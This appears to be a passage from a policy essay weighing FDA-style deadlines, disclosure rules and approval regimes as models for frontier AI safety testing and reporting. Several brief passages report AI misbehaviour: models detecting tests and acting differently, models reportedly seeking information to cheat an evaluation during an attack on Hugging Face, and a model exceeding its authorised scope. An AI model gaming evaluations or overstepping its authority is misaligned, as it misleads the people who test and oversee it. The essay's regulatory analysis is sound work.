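The 2012 study used 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Near-deadline drugs had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The second estimate is very imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 32.

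Difficult drugs take longer to review. If reviewers approve the easy ones early and argue about the rest until the deadline, the drugs approved near the deadline will have more problems even if nobody rushed. Carpenter and colleagues tried to address this by comparing those drugs with ones that took a similar time to approve before 1992, and say the result held up. They also suggest how haste could do harm. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they rushed to finalise drug labels at the end of a review. With another month, a reviewer might still have approved a drug but put the right warning on its label. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before a committee of outside advisers.

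FDA researchers rejected this conclusion too. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli say the 2012 study contains clear errors and omits obvious confounding variables. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant link between the deadlines and later safety problems. All three also worked on *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), which concludes that the FDA might not be able to avoid such problems using the data it has at approval. If that is right, more time would not have helped. However, the 2017 study tested information that is easy to quantify, and a reviewer who reads a long application carefully may notice things that are hard to quantify.

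The FDA's economists were defending their agency's work, and Carpenter was defending his own finding, so a study by a separate team is useful. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that this study covered 222 drugs and biological products approved from 2001 to 2010 and also found significantly more safety problems after near-deadline approvals. This makes it less likely that errors in Carpenter's data alone produced the link, but it doesn't settle whether haste or difficult drugs caused it.

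People also rush when no official deadline exists. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in several countries approved far more drugs in December than in any other month. Approvals also rose at the ends of months and before national holidays, such as Thanksgiving in the United States and Lunar New Year in Asia. Drugs approved at these times had more reported side effects, including deaths, and they found no sign that the December drugs were harder to review. They think officials were rushing to finish pending work. An AI company that wants to launch before a conference or the end of a quarter could rush in much the same way, even without a legal deadline.

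More side effects do not prove that the faster decisions did more harm than good. Cohen and colleagues accept that if regulators are normally too cautious, rushing could benefit patients by getting useful drugs to them sooner, but they could not measure those benefits. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, partly because of extra staff, and the patients who got effective drugs a year earlier clearly gained.

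Deadlines set by Congress have had mixed results across the rest of the American government. Data in Gersen and O'Connell's *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008) suggest that deadlines speed agencies up modestly, and that agencies facing one are more likely to issue a rule without first asking for public comments. Agencies have also missed more than 1,400 deadlines, according to Mastrodimos (2023), who notes that a single 1984 law on hazardous waste set at least 44 for the Environmental Protection Agency. An office with that many deadlines will probably take staff away from work that has none, however important that work is.

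### When the developer chooses the date

Unlike FDA reviewers, who cannot move their target dates, an AI developer can postpone a launch, so a report due at release need not force it to rush. But the company may have promised the model to customers or may be trying to beat a competitor, and managers then treat the launch date as fixed.

Launch deadlines were compressing safety tests before any law required a safety report. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date, and had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

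In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that staff and outside groups were getting days to test models, when they had previously had several months. Some testers had less than a week with OpenAI's o3 model before its planned release. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

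OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests more efficient, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is reasonable for some tests. If a computer can run 2,000 biology questions overnight, a developer gains nothing by spreading them over a month. Automation helps much less when testers don't yet know what they are looking for, or when they need to watch novices use the model in a laboratory. The length of testing is therefore a poor measure of its quality by itself, though a very short period rules out some kinds of test.

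Some testing periods were still short in 2026. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, and the UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, both well under the 20 business days the EU Code suggests. Neither figure includes the developer's own testing, which may have started earlier.

Developers have also delayed releases for safety reasons. OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in July 2025 to run more safety tests, and released it in August. In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Later that month, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. These cases show that test results can still stop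 a launch, even at companies under strong commercial pressure. However, the two 2026 delays became public after the attack on Hugging Face, when the companies had unusually strong reasons to be careful.

Nobody appears to have shown that a reporting deadline shortened any of these tests, though it plausibly could. The same staff often do the testing and write the report. If they have 20 days before a fixed launch and need five to write the report, only 15 are left for testing. The law sets a deadline only for the report. A company could reduce the problem by drafting most of the report early and adding the results at the end.

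### Reasons not to look

A company that tests voluntarily can advertise a good result and withhold a bad one. If it must publish the result either way, it has less reason to test. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) analyze this problem in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*.

Suppose a test costs $1 million. It has an 80% chance of a good result, which would bring in $3 million in extra profit, and a 20% chance of a bad one, which would cost the company $20 million if customers heard about it. When disclosure is voluntary, the company can expect to gain $1.4 million by testing (80% of $3 million, minus the cost of the test). When disclosure is mandatory, it must also subtract 20% of $20 million, which leaves an expected loss of $2.6 million, so it is better off not testing. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that customers don't become suspicious when a company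 reports no test.

Polinsky and Shavell find that the problem disappears if companies must pay for all the harm their products cause, because a company then wants to discover a danger before its customers do. It also largely disappears if the law requires the test itself.

A duty to disclose safety data can coexist with very little testing, as happened under American chemicals law. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company planning to make a new chemical had to hand over any safety data it already had, but generally did not have to produce any. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that, by the Environmental Protection Agency's estimate, only about 15% of companies' notices included health or safety test data. This does not prove that the duty discouraged testing, because companies may have wanted to save money on chemicals that might never sell.

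SB 53 carries some of the same risk, because a developer that suspects its model can sabotage research could leave that test out of its framework and have nothing to report. The EU Code carries less of this risk because its signatories must assess loss of control.

There is no clear public case of an AI developer dropping a dangerous-capability test because it would have to publish the result. Outsiders would find such a case very hard to detect, so the lack of one is weak evidence that it never happens. In 2026, OpenAI published results it might have preferred to keep private, which is some evidence against the concern that developers avoid such tests. These results included the six universal jailbreaks in the GPT-5.3-Codex card and the Critical cybersecurity rating it gave a later model, GPT-6 Astra.

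There is stronger evidence that companies benefit from vague promises. OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex partly by calling its own framework ambiguous, and Anthropic wrote a legal framework much thinner than its voluntary policy. These facts don't prove that either company chose its wording to avoid liability.

Companies have also released models to the public as "previews" before publishing a safety report, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. That was before SB 53 took effect, so Google cannot have chosen the label to avoid the law. The label would not reliably avoid the law now either, because a preview offered for ordinary work counts as deployment in California.

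Internal use is a safer way to avoid the deadline. A developer could keep its most capable model private, use it to write software or design the next model, and owe California only confidential summaries of its risk assessments. Developers already do a lot of work with unreleased models for good commercial reasons, and no public evidence shows that any kept a model private to avoid a transparency report. The incentive to do so would grow if lawmakers made the duties at release much heavier without changing those for internal use.

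### Four remedies and their costs

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on day 60. Its own staff begin testing an early version on day 32. Outside testers get the final version on day 46, which leaves them ten business days. The table shows what four possible rules would change if the minimum period were 20 business days and the longest extension were 15.

| Rule | Earliest launch | Main cost |
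|---|---|---|
| Minimum testing period, counted from the developer's first test | Day 60 | Little delay here, but little protection |
| Minimum period, counted from outside testers' access to the final version | Day 74 | Two weeks' delay, and more if the model changes |
| Duty to list tests not run | Day 60 | Some staff time; may point attackers to gaps |
| Right to extend, with reasons | Day 60, with tests finished by day 81 | Three weeks of use before the tests are complete |

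A minimum period is easy to enforce if the record has reliable dates, but the developer can satisfy it by starting tests early on an unfinished model. Counting the period from when outsiders get access prevents this. The resulting two-week delay might cost a company of Anthropic's size about $80 million, using the earlier assumptions for a launch that raises revenue by 10%.

The deadline rules also need to cover changes to the model during testing. If testers find a serious fault on day 53 and the developer retrains the model that day, restarting the clock would delay the launch until day 81. That would give the developer a reason to leave the fault unfixed or hide it behind a filter. A better rule would add a shorter period for changes that fix a problem the testers had reported. Similarly, when a company submits major new information during a drug review, the FDA can extend its target date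 by three months instead of starting again.

Users also lose something from these delays. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an opinion piece, argues that requiring approval for AI models would repeat the harm done by slow drug approvals. Its main example is propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The FDA didn't approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. A two-week wait is far shorter, but it could still do harm if the new model was much better at finding security flaws and criminals were already exploiting them. In such a case, an official could waive part of the minimum, provided the developer first released the model only to people who defend computer systems.

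A company can also estimate roughly when a delay is worthwhile. A two-week delay that costs society $80 million is justified if the extra tests reduce the chance of a $10 billion accident by at least 0.8 percentage points. Tests of a small update to a weak model would probably not reduce the risk that much, but tests of a model with new hacking abilities easily could. The company's lost profit only approximates the cost to society, because some customers would buy from a competitor in the meantime and others would lose benefits worth more than the price they would have paid.

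A duty to list tests not run is much less burdensome, and it directly addresses the incentive to avoid looking for problems. For example, a developer would have to state that it had not tested whether the model could evade monitoring, and explain why. The list needs a fixed starting point, such as the risks named in the EU Code, because nobody can list every test they could have run. Developers could give the most sensitive details to a regulator in confidence. The main danger is that every company copies the same vague explanation, such as "no reliable method exists". If that happens, officials should ask what the company tried.

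A right to extend makes sense when a laboratory study overruns for an honest reason. But companies and regulators can get used to extensions. The FDA, for example, lengthened the timetables of more than half of the required paediatric studies that McGonigle and colleagues examined. An AI developer can get more time by delaying its launch, so it should rarely need permission to finish a safety test after release. Extensions are easier to justify for the written report, as in the EU Code, as long as the developer gives the date each test ended.

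Lawmakers could reasonably require the list of missing tests for every frontier model, because it takes little effort to produce. They would do better to reserve a minimum testing period, counted from the day outside testers get access, for models substantially more capable than their predecessors, because testers are most likely to find something unexpected in those.

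## How far do these precedents carry over to AI?

A rule that works for drugs or factories may fail for AI models. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) sets out the conditions for effective "approval regulation", in which a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company can proceed. The regulator has to identify the companies, tell one product from another, see that tests are happening, measure the risk and stop anyone who skips the process. AI developers are easier to identify than the sponsors of drug trials, but most of the other conditions are harder to meet.

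### A few developers, most of them in one country

Deadlines and tracking should be easier to run for AI than for drug trials because far fewer companies are involved. In 2026 the FDA had to chase more than 2,200 sponsors for missing trial results. The chairs of the EU Code drafted its safety chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. If 15 developers each released six models a year, an official would have 90 reports to track, or fewer than two a week. One person could keep the list, though people would still argue about previews and updates.

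A developer would also struggle to hide a new model, though it could hide a short test much more easily. Carpenter and Ezell point out that training a model takes so much computing power that data-centre operators could notice it.

American regulators also benefit from having the leading developers in their own country. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, American developers have made every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. But if an American regulator blocked a dangerous model, a foreign developer might release an equally capable one within a year. Carpenter and Ezell think common international rules matter far more for AI than for drugs, because harm from a model can spread so widely. They also warn that cheaper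 training could let many small organisations build capable models, in which case the list of developers to regulate would no longer be short.

### A product that keeps changing

A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, so researchers can pool data from thousands of patients. A developer can give an AI model new tools, instructions or filters at any time, and other companies can retrain it or build it into their own products. Evidence about one version may not apply to the next. Event-triggered deadlines work less well for AI because somebody first has to decide whether a change has created a new product.

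The FDA, which many reformers want to copy, has run into this problem with medical devices that use generative AI, and is unsure how well its own approach suits the technology. In August 2026, it asked for comments on a "competency assessment" inspired by how doctors train and qualify, in which benchmark tests would come before clinical confirmation (FDA, 2026). The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

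Its record on postmarketing studies is a reason to be wary of that trade. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can log how customers use it, while a drug company relies heavily on doctors and patients to report side effects. Monitoring after release could therefore work better for AI than for drugs, unless the developer has released the weights.

### No agreed way to measure the danger

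Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and know how to count cases. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, researchers can be 95% confident that the rate among similar patients is below about 1 in 1,000. If a model refuses 3,000 dangerous requests in a test, they can't put the same limit on how often it will comply with real attackers, because attackers will look for requests the testers didn't think of.

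Carpenter and Ezell consider this perhaps the greatest obstacle to FDA-style approval for AI. They liken attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour in a model to financial stress tests, which check whether an institution would survive an imagined crisis. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that the FDA's methods fit particular applications better than general-purpose models. An official can check whether a tool reads X-rays correctly, but cannot list in advance everything that might go wrong with the model it is built on. For general-purpose models, the institute suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system.

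Without agreed tests, an official can still record that a report arrived on time, but a public tracker would show the same green tick for a developer that ran a demanding biology test as for one that ran an easy test.

Unlike a drug, an AI model may also be able to detect that it is being tested. Carpenter and Ezell warn that training may lead advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in ordinary use. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models were looking for information that would let them cheat on the evaluation. An audit trail does not protect against this, because even an honest developer would record the misleading score. Evaluators can disguise their tests as ordinary work and compare the results with the model's behaviour after release.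 Drug regulators have never needed to do this, so their experience offers little help.

### Danger before launch, and who can see it

A failed drug poses little risk if the company never releases it, but someone could steal an unreleased AI model and use it. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a deadline at release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

Drug law does have an earlier checkpoint, because American companies need FDA clearance before they test a new drug on people. The AI equivalent would be a check before a developer runs risky tests or lets its staff use a model widely. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommends that developers notify regulators of large training runs. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is generally cautious about new AI rules but finds it practical in principle to make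 developers evaluate an internal model before using it to build the next one. He asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether the model was safe enough.

Regulators also see less of AI testing than of drug trials. The FDA follows a trial on roughly the same schedule as the company running it, while California gets only published reports, confidential summaries and incident notices. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation had nominally completed 40 pre-deployment evaluations by May 2026, according to Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, but its access depended on voluntary agreements.

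The AI Office's safety unit would also be small compared with established regulators, but it could still read every report carefully if it hired people able to judge the reports and had enough access to check their contents. Carpenter and Ezell cite more than 60,000 bank examiners in American government agencies in 2022. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, Britain's nuclear regulator had about 700 staff and its aviation regulator more than 1,000. The Code's chairs hoped for 100 in the safety unit, which, with 15 providers, would be almost seven people per company.

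### What a one-year deadline would mean for AI

American law generally gives sponsors a year after a clinical trial's completion to report its results. The lead on Epoch AI's index of AI models has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At that rate, the lead would typically change about seven times before a one-year deadline arrived.

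A fairer conversion keeps the deadline at the same proportion of the product's life:

equivalent deadline = drug deadline × (AI product cycle ÷ drug product cycle)

If a new drug has ten years on the market before cheaper copies appear, a one-year deadline takes up a tenth of that time. The same share of seven weeks is about five days. The table gives rough estimates of what an official or outside evaluator could check in five days.

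| Check | Time needed | Possible in five days? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the report exists and gives the model version and test dates | Under an hour | Yes |
| Whether it covers every test the developer promised | About a day | Yes |
| Whether the log matches its earlier fingerprints | Minutes | Yes |
| Whether 2,000 biology questions give a similar score again | Overnight | Yes, with access to the model |
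| A full outside evaluation of the length the EU Code suggests | 20 business days | No |
| A test in which an agent works alone for weeks | Weeks | No |
| A search for abilities nobody expected | Two months for some of GPT-4's | No |

Some tests already last for weeks. In the MirrorCode benchmark, Epoch AI and METR let models write software by themselves for weeks at a time, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). MirrorCode measures coding skill, but a test of whether an agent stays under control during a long project could take just as long. As models become able to work longer, some tests may take up more of the time before a rival overtakes the model being tested.

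Several existing time limits are long compared with a seven-week lead. The FDA gives a sponsor 30 days after a formal notice, which is more than half of that lead. The median American trial in the 2020 study reported 59 days late, and a model with the same delay would probably have lost the lead before anyone read its report. By the time of an annual audit in Illinois, the lead could have changed seven times.

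However, customers can keep using a model after it loses the lead. If they used it for a year, the proportional deadline would be about five weeks. Many new leaders also score only slightly higher than the previous one. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about two points every seven weeks. Its 90% confidence interval for OpenAI's o1 spans almost three points, so some changes of leader may be measurement error. Readers may therefore still learn something about a new model from its predecessor's results.

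Scaling the deadline also makes sense only for harms that build up with use. If a doctor learns about a side effect after one year instead of ten, most future patients benefit. But a model that helps someone attack a power grid could do so on its first day, and a report five days later would not help the victims. Tests for catastrophic risks therefore need to end before release, regardless of the length of the product cycle. The five-day figure is a better guide for duties after release, such as reporting a change to a filter or answering a regulator's question.

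### The debate over an FDA for AI

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, makes one of the fullest cases for borrowing from the FDA. It interviewed 20 experts and concluded that general-purpose models are at least as complex as the medical devices in the FDA's highest risk class, and more novel. It wants developers to prove a model is safe before they can sell it, with third-party audits as part of the approval. It accepts that FDA-style tests might miss unexpected abilities and that regulators would depend on the industry for expertise.

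AI Now Institute agrees that regulators have the most power before a product reaches the market. It takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency, and focuses more on how the FDA made companies produce evidence about their drugs. It argues that requiring documentation would by itself help officials investigate AI developers. It also points out that doctors can refuse to prescribe a poor drug and insurers can refuse to pay for it, which protects patients when the FDA makes a mistake. There are few comparable gatekeepers between AI developers and their customers.

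Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful about approval but don't rule it out. They expect regulators to learn from lighter rules first, as American drug regulators did. A 1906 law let the government remove drugs from sale, review before sale began in the 1930s, and proof that a drug works became mandatory only in 1962. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval but also lists steps governments should take before applying it to frontier models. Both sides therefore agree that regulators have work to do first, and differ mainly on how soon approval could follow.

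In a Carnegie report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect that before allowing a model to be deployed, many governments will want assurance that its developer has tested it properly. They suggest that the evidence developers disclose under SB 53 could provide some of that assurance.

This gradual approach depends on regulators having time to learn, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a catastrophe could come first. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues for licensing on the grounds that nobody can compensate the victims of an existential disaster. This is a good reason to act before the tests are perfect. But the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX gave passengers false assurance, and approval based on poor AI tests could give a model's users the same false assurance.

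American officials have considered a weaker version. In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared a planned executive order to the FDA. Görgen reports that the draft gave the government 90 days' access to certain models before launch, but made cooperation voluntary and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. President Trump postponed the order over fears that it would hold back American companies. In June he signed a version under which the government asks developers for up to 30 days' access, according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). In July, the outgoing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said there would be no formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

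Görgen objects that the plan lacked the features that make the FDA accountable. Congress created the FDA, the public can comment on its rules, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. The draft order would have had the National Security Agency evaluate models in secret.

The government can evidently restrict a model without an FDA-style agency for AI. In June, the Commerce Department invoked export controls to make Anthropic cut off its latest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, cite this as an example of relying on laws written for other purposes, and want Congress to create an expert agency that can require safety tests. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, instead fears a regulator controlled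 by the White House, given the administration's conduct, and prefers independent standards and auditing.

Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has proposed a body like FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration might soon agree on this approach. Such a body could hire specialists quickly and update its tests without waiting for Congress. However, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft have praised the idea, and the evidence on auditors gives outsiders reason to ask who would appoint the body's staff and control its budget.

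### Would strict rules protect the largest companies?

If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.4% of revenue from a company earning $5 billion and 20% from one earning $100 million. Critics therefore fear that strict rules would protect established developers from competition. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the changes OpenAI wants to SB 53 could create a regulatory "moat", but added that the protections might be necessary anyway. The Ada Lovelace Institute shares the concern about cost and suggests lighter requirements for smaller companies with fewer users.

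The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, takes a similar approach. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter amuseonx, the bill would require annual independent audits of large developers. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation. In remarks quoted in thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, argues that the federal government can't verify every model itself and should accredit private organisations. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to review the most advanced models itself.

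The newsletter's main objection is that assessors could be scarce. Its example is a city with three qualified bridge inspectors and a nine-month wait for each appointment. If AI assessors were that scarce, the lead on Epoch AI's index would typically change five times before a company got its appointment. Size thresholds protect small companies from this delay, but not a company that has just outgrown them. The objection is much weaker against publication deadlines and public lists, which add little burden once a company has done the tests.

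### Which lessons apply

| Lesson from the precedents | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a list of reports due and overdue | Yes | Few companies owe reports, and the list only needs dates |
| Require the filing before sale | Yes | A developer that can't launch without filing has a strong reason to file |
| Don't let a company choose and pay its own auditor | Yes | An auditor who wants repeat business has the same reason to be lenient in any industry |
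| Keep dated records that nobody can secretly alter | Yes | Computers can record the time and version automatically |
| Let officials refuse approval because of a bad result | Only with agreed tests | Officials need a standard for saying that a result is too dangerous |
| Pay auditors according to their accuracy | Only with agreed tests | A second evaluator may get a different score by using better prompts, so a gap doesn't prove that the auditor was careless |
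| Rank companies by their test results | Only with agreed tests | Scores from different tests aren't comparable |
| Allow a year to report results | No | The lead changes about seven times in a year |
| Treat one approval as lasting for years | No | The developer and its customers keep changing the product |
| Infer a low risk of disaster from a large, clean sample | No | Attackers choose their requests and a model may detect the test |
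| Rely on a check at sale alone | No | A model can cause harm while it is still inside the company |

Experts could agree on tests for one danger at a time. In a hacking test, an agent either breaks into the copied network or fails to, and another laboratory can repeat the attempt. Such results are fairly close to the clear outcomes that drug regulators use. Experts are much further from agreeing on how to test whether a model would evade human control. A regulator might therefore be able to block a model's release over hacking results years before it could defend blocking one over loss of control.
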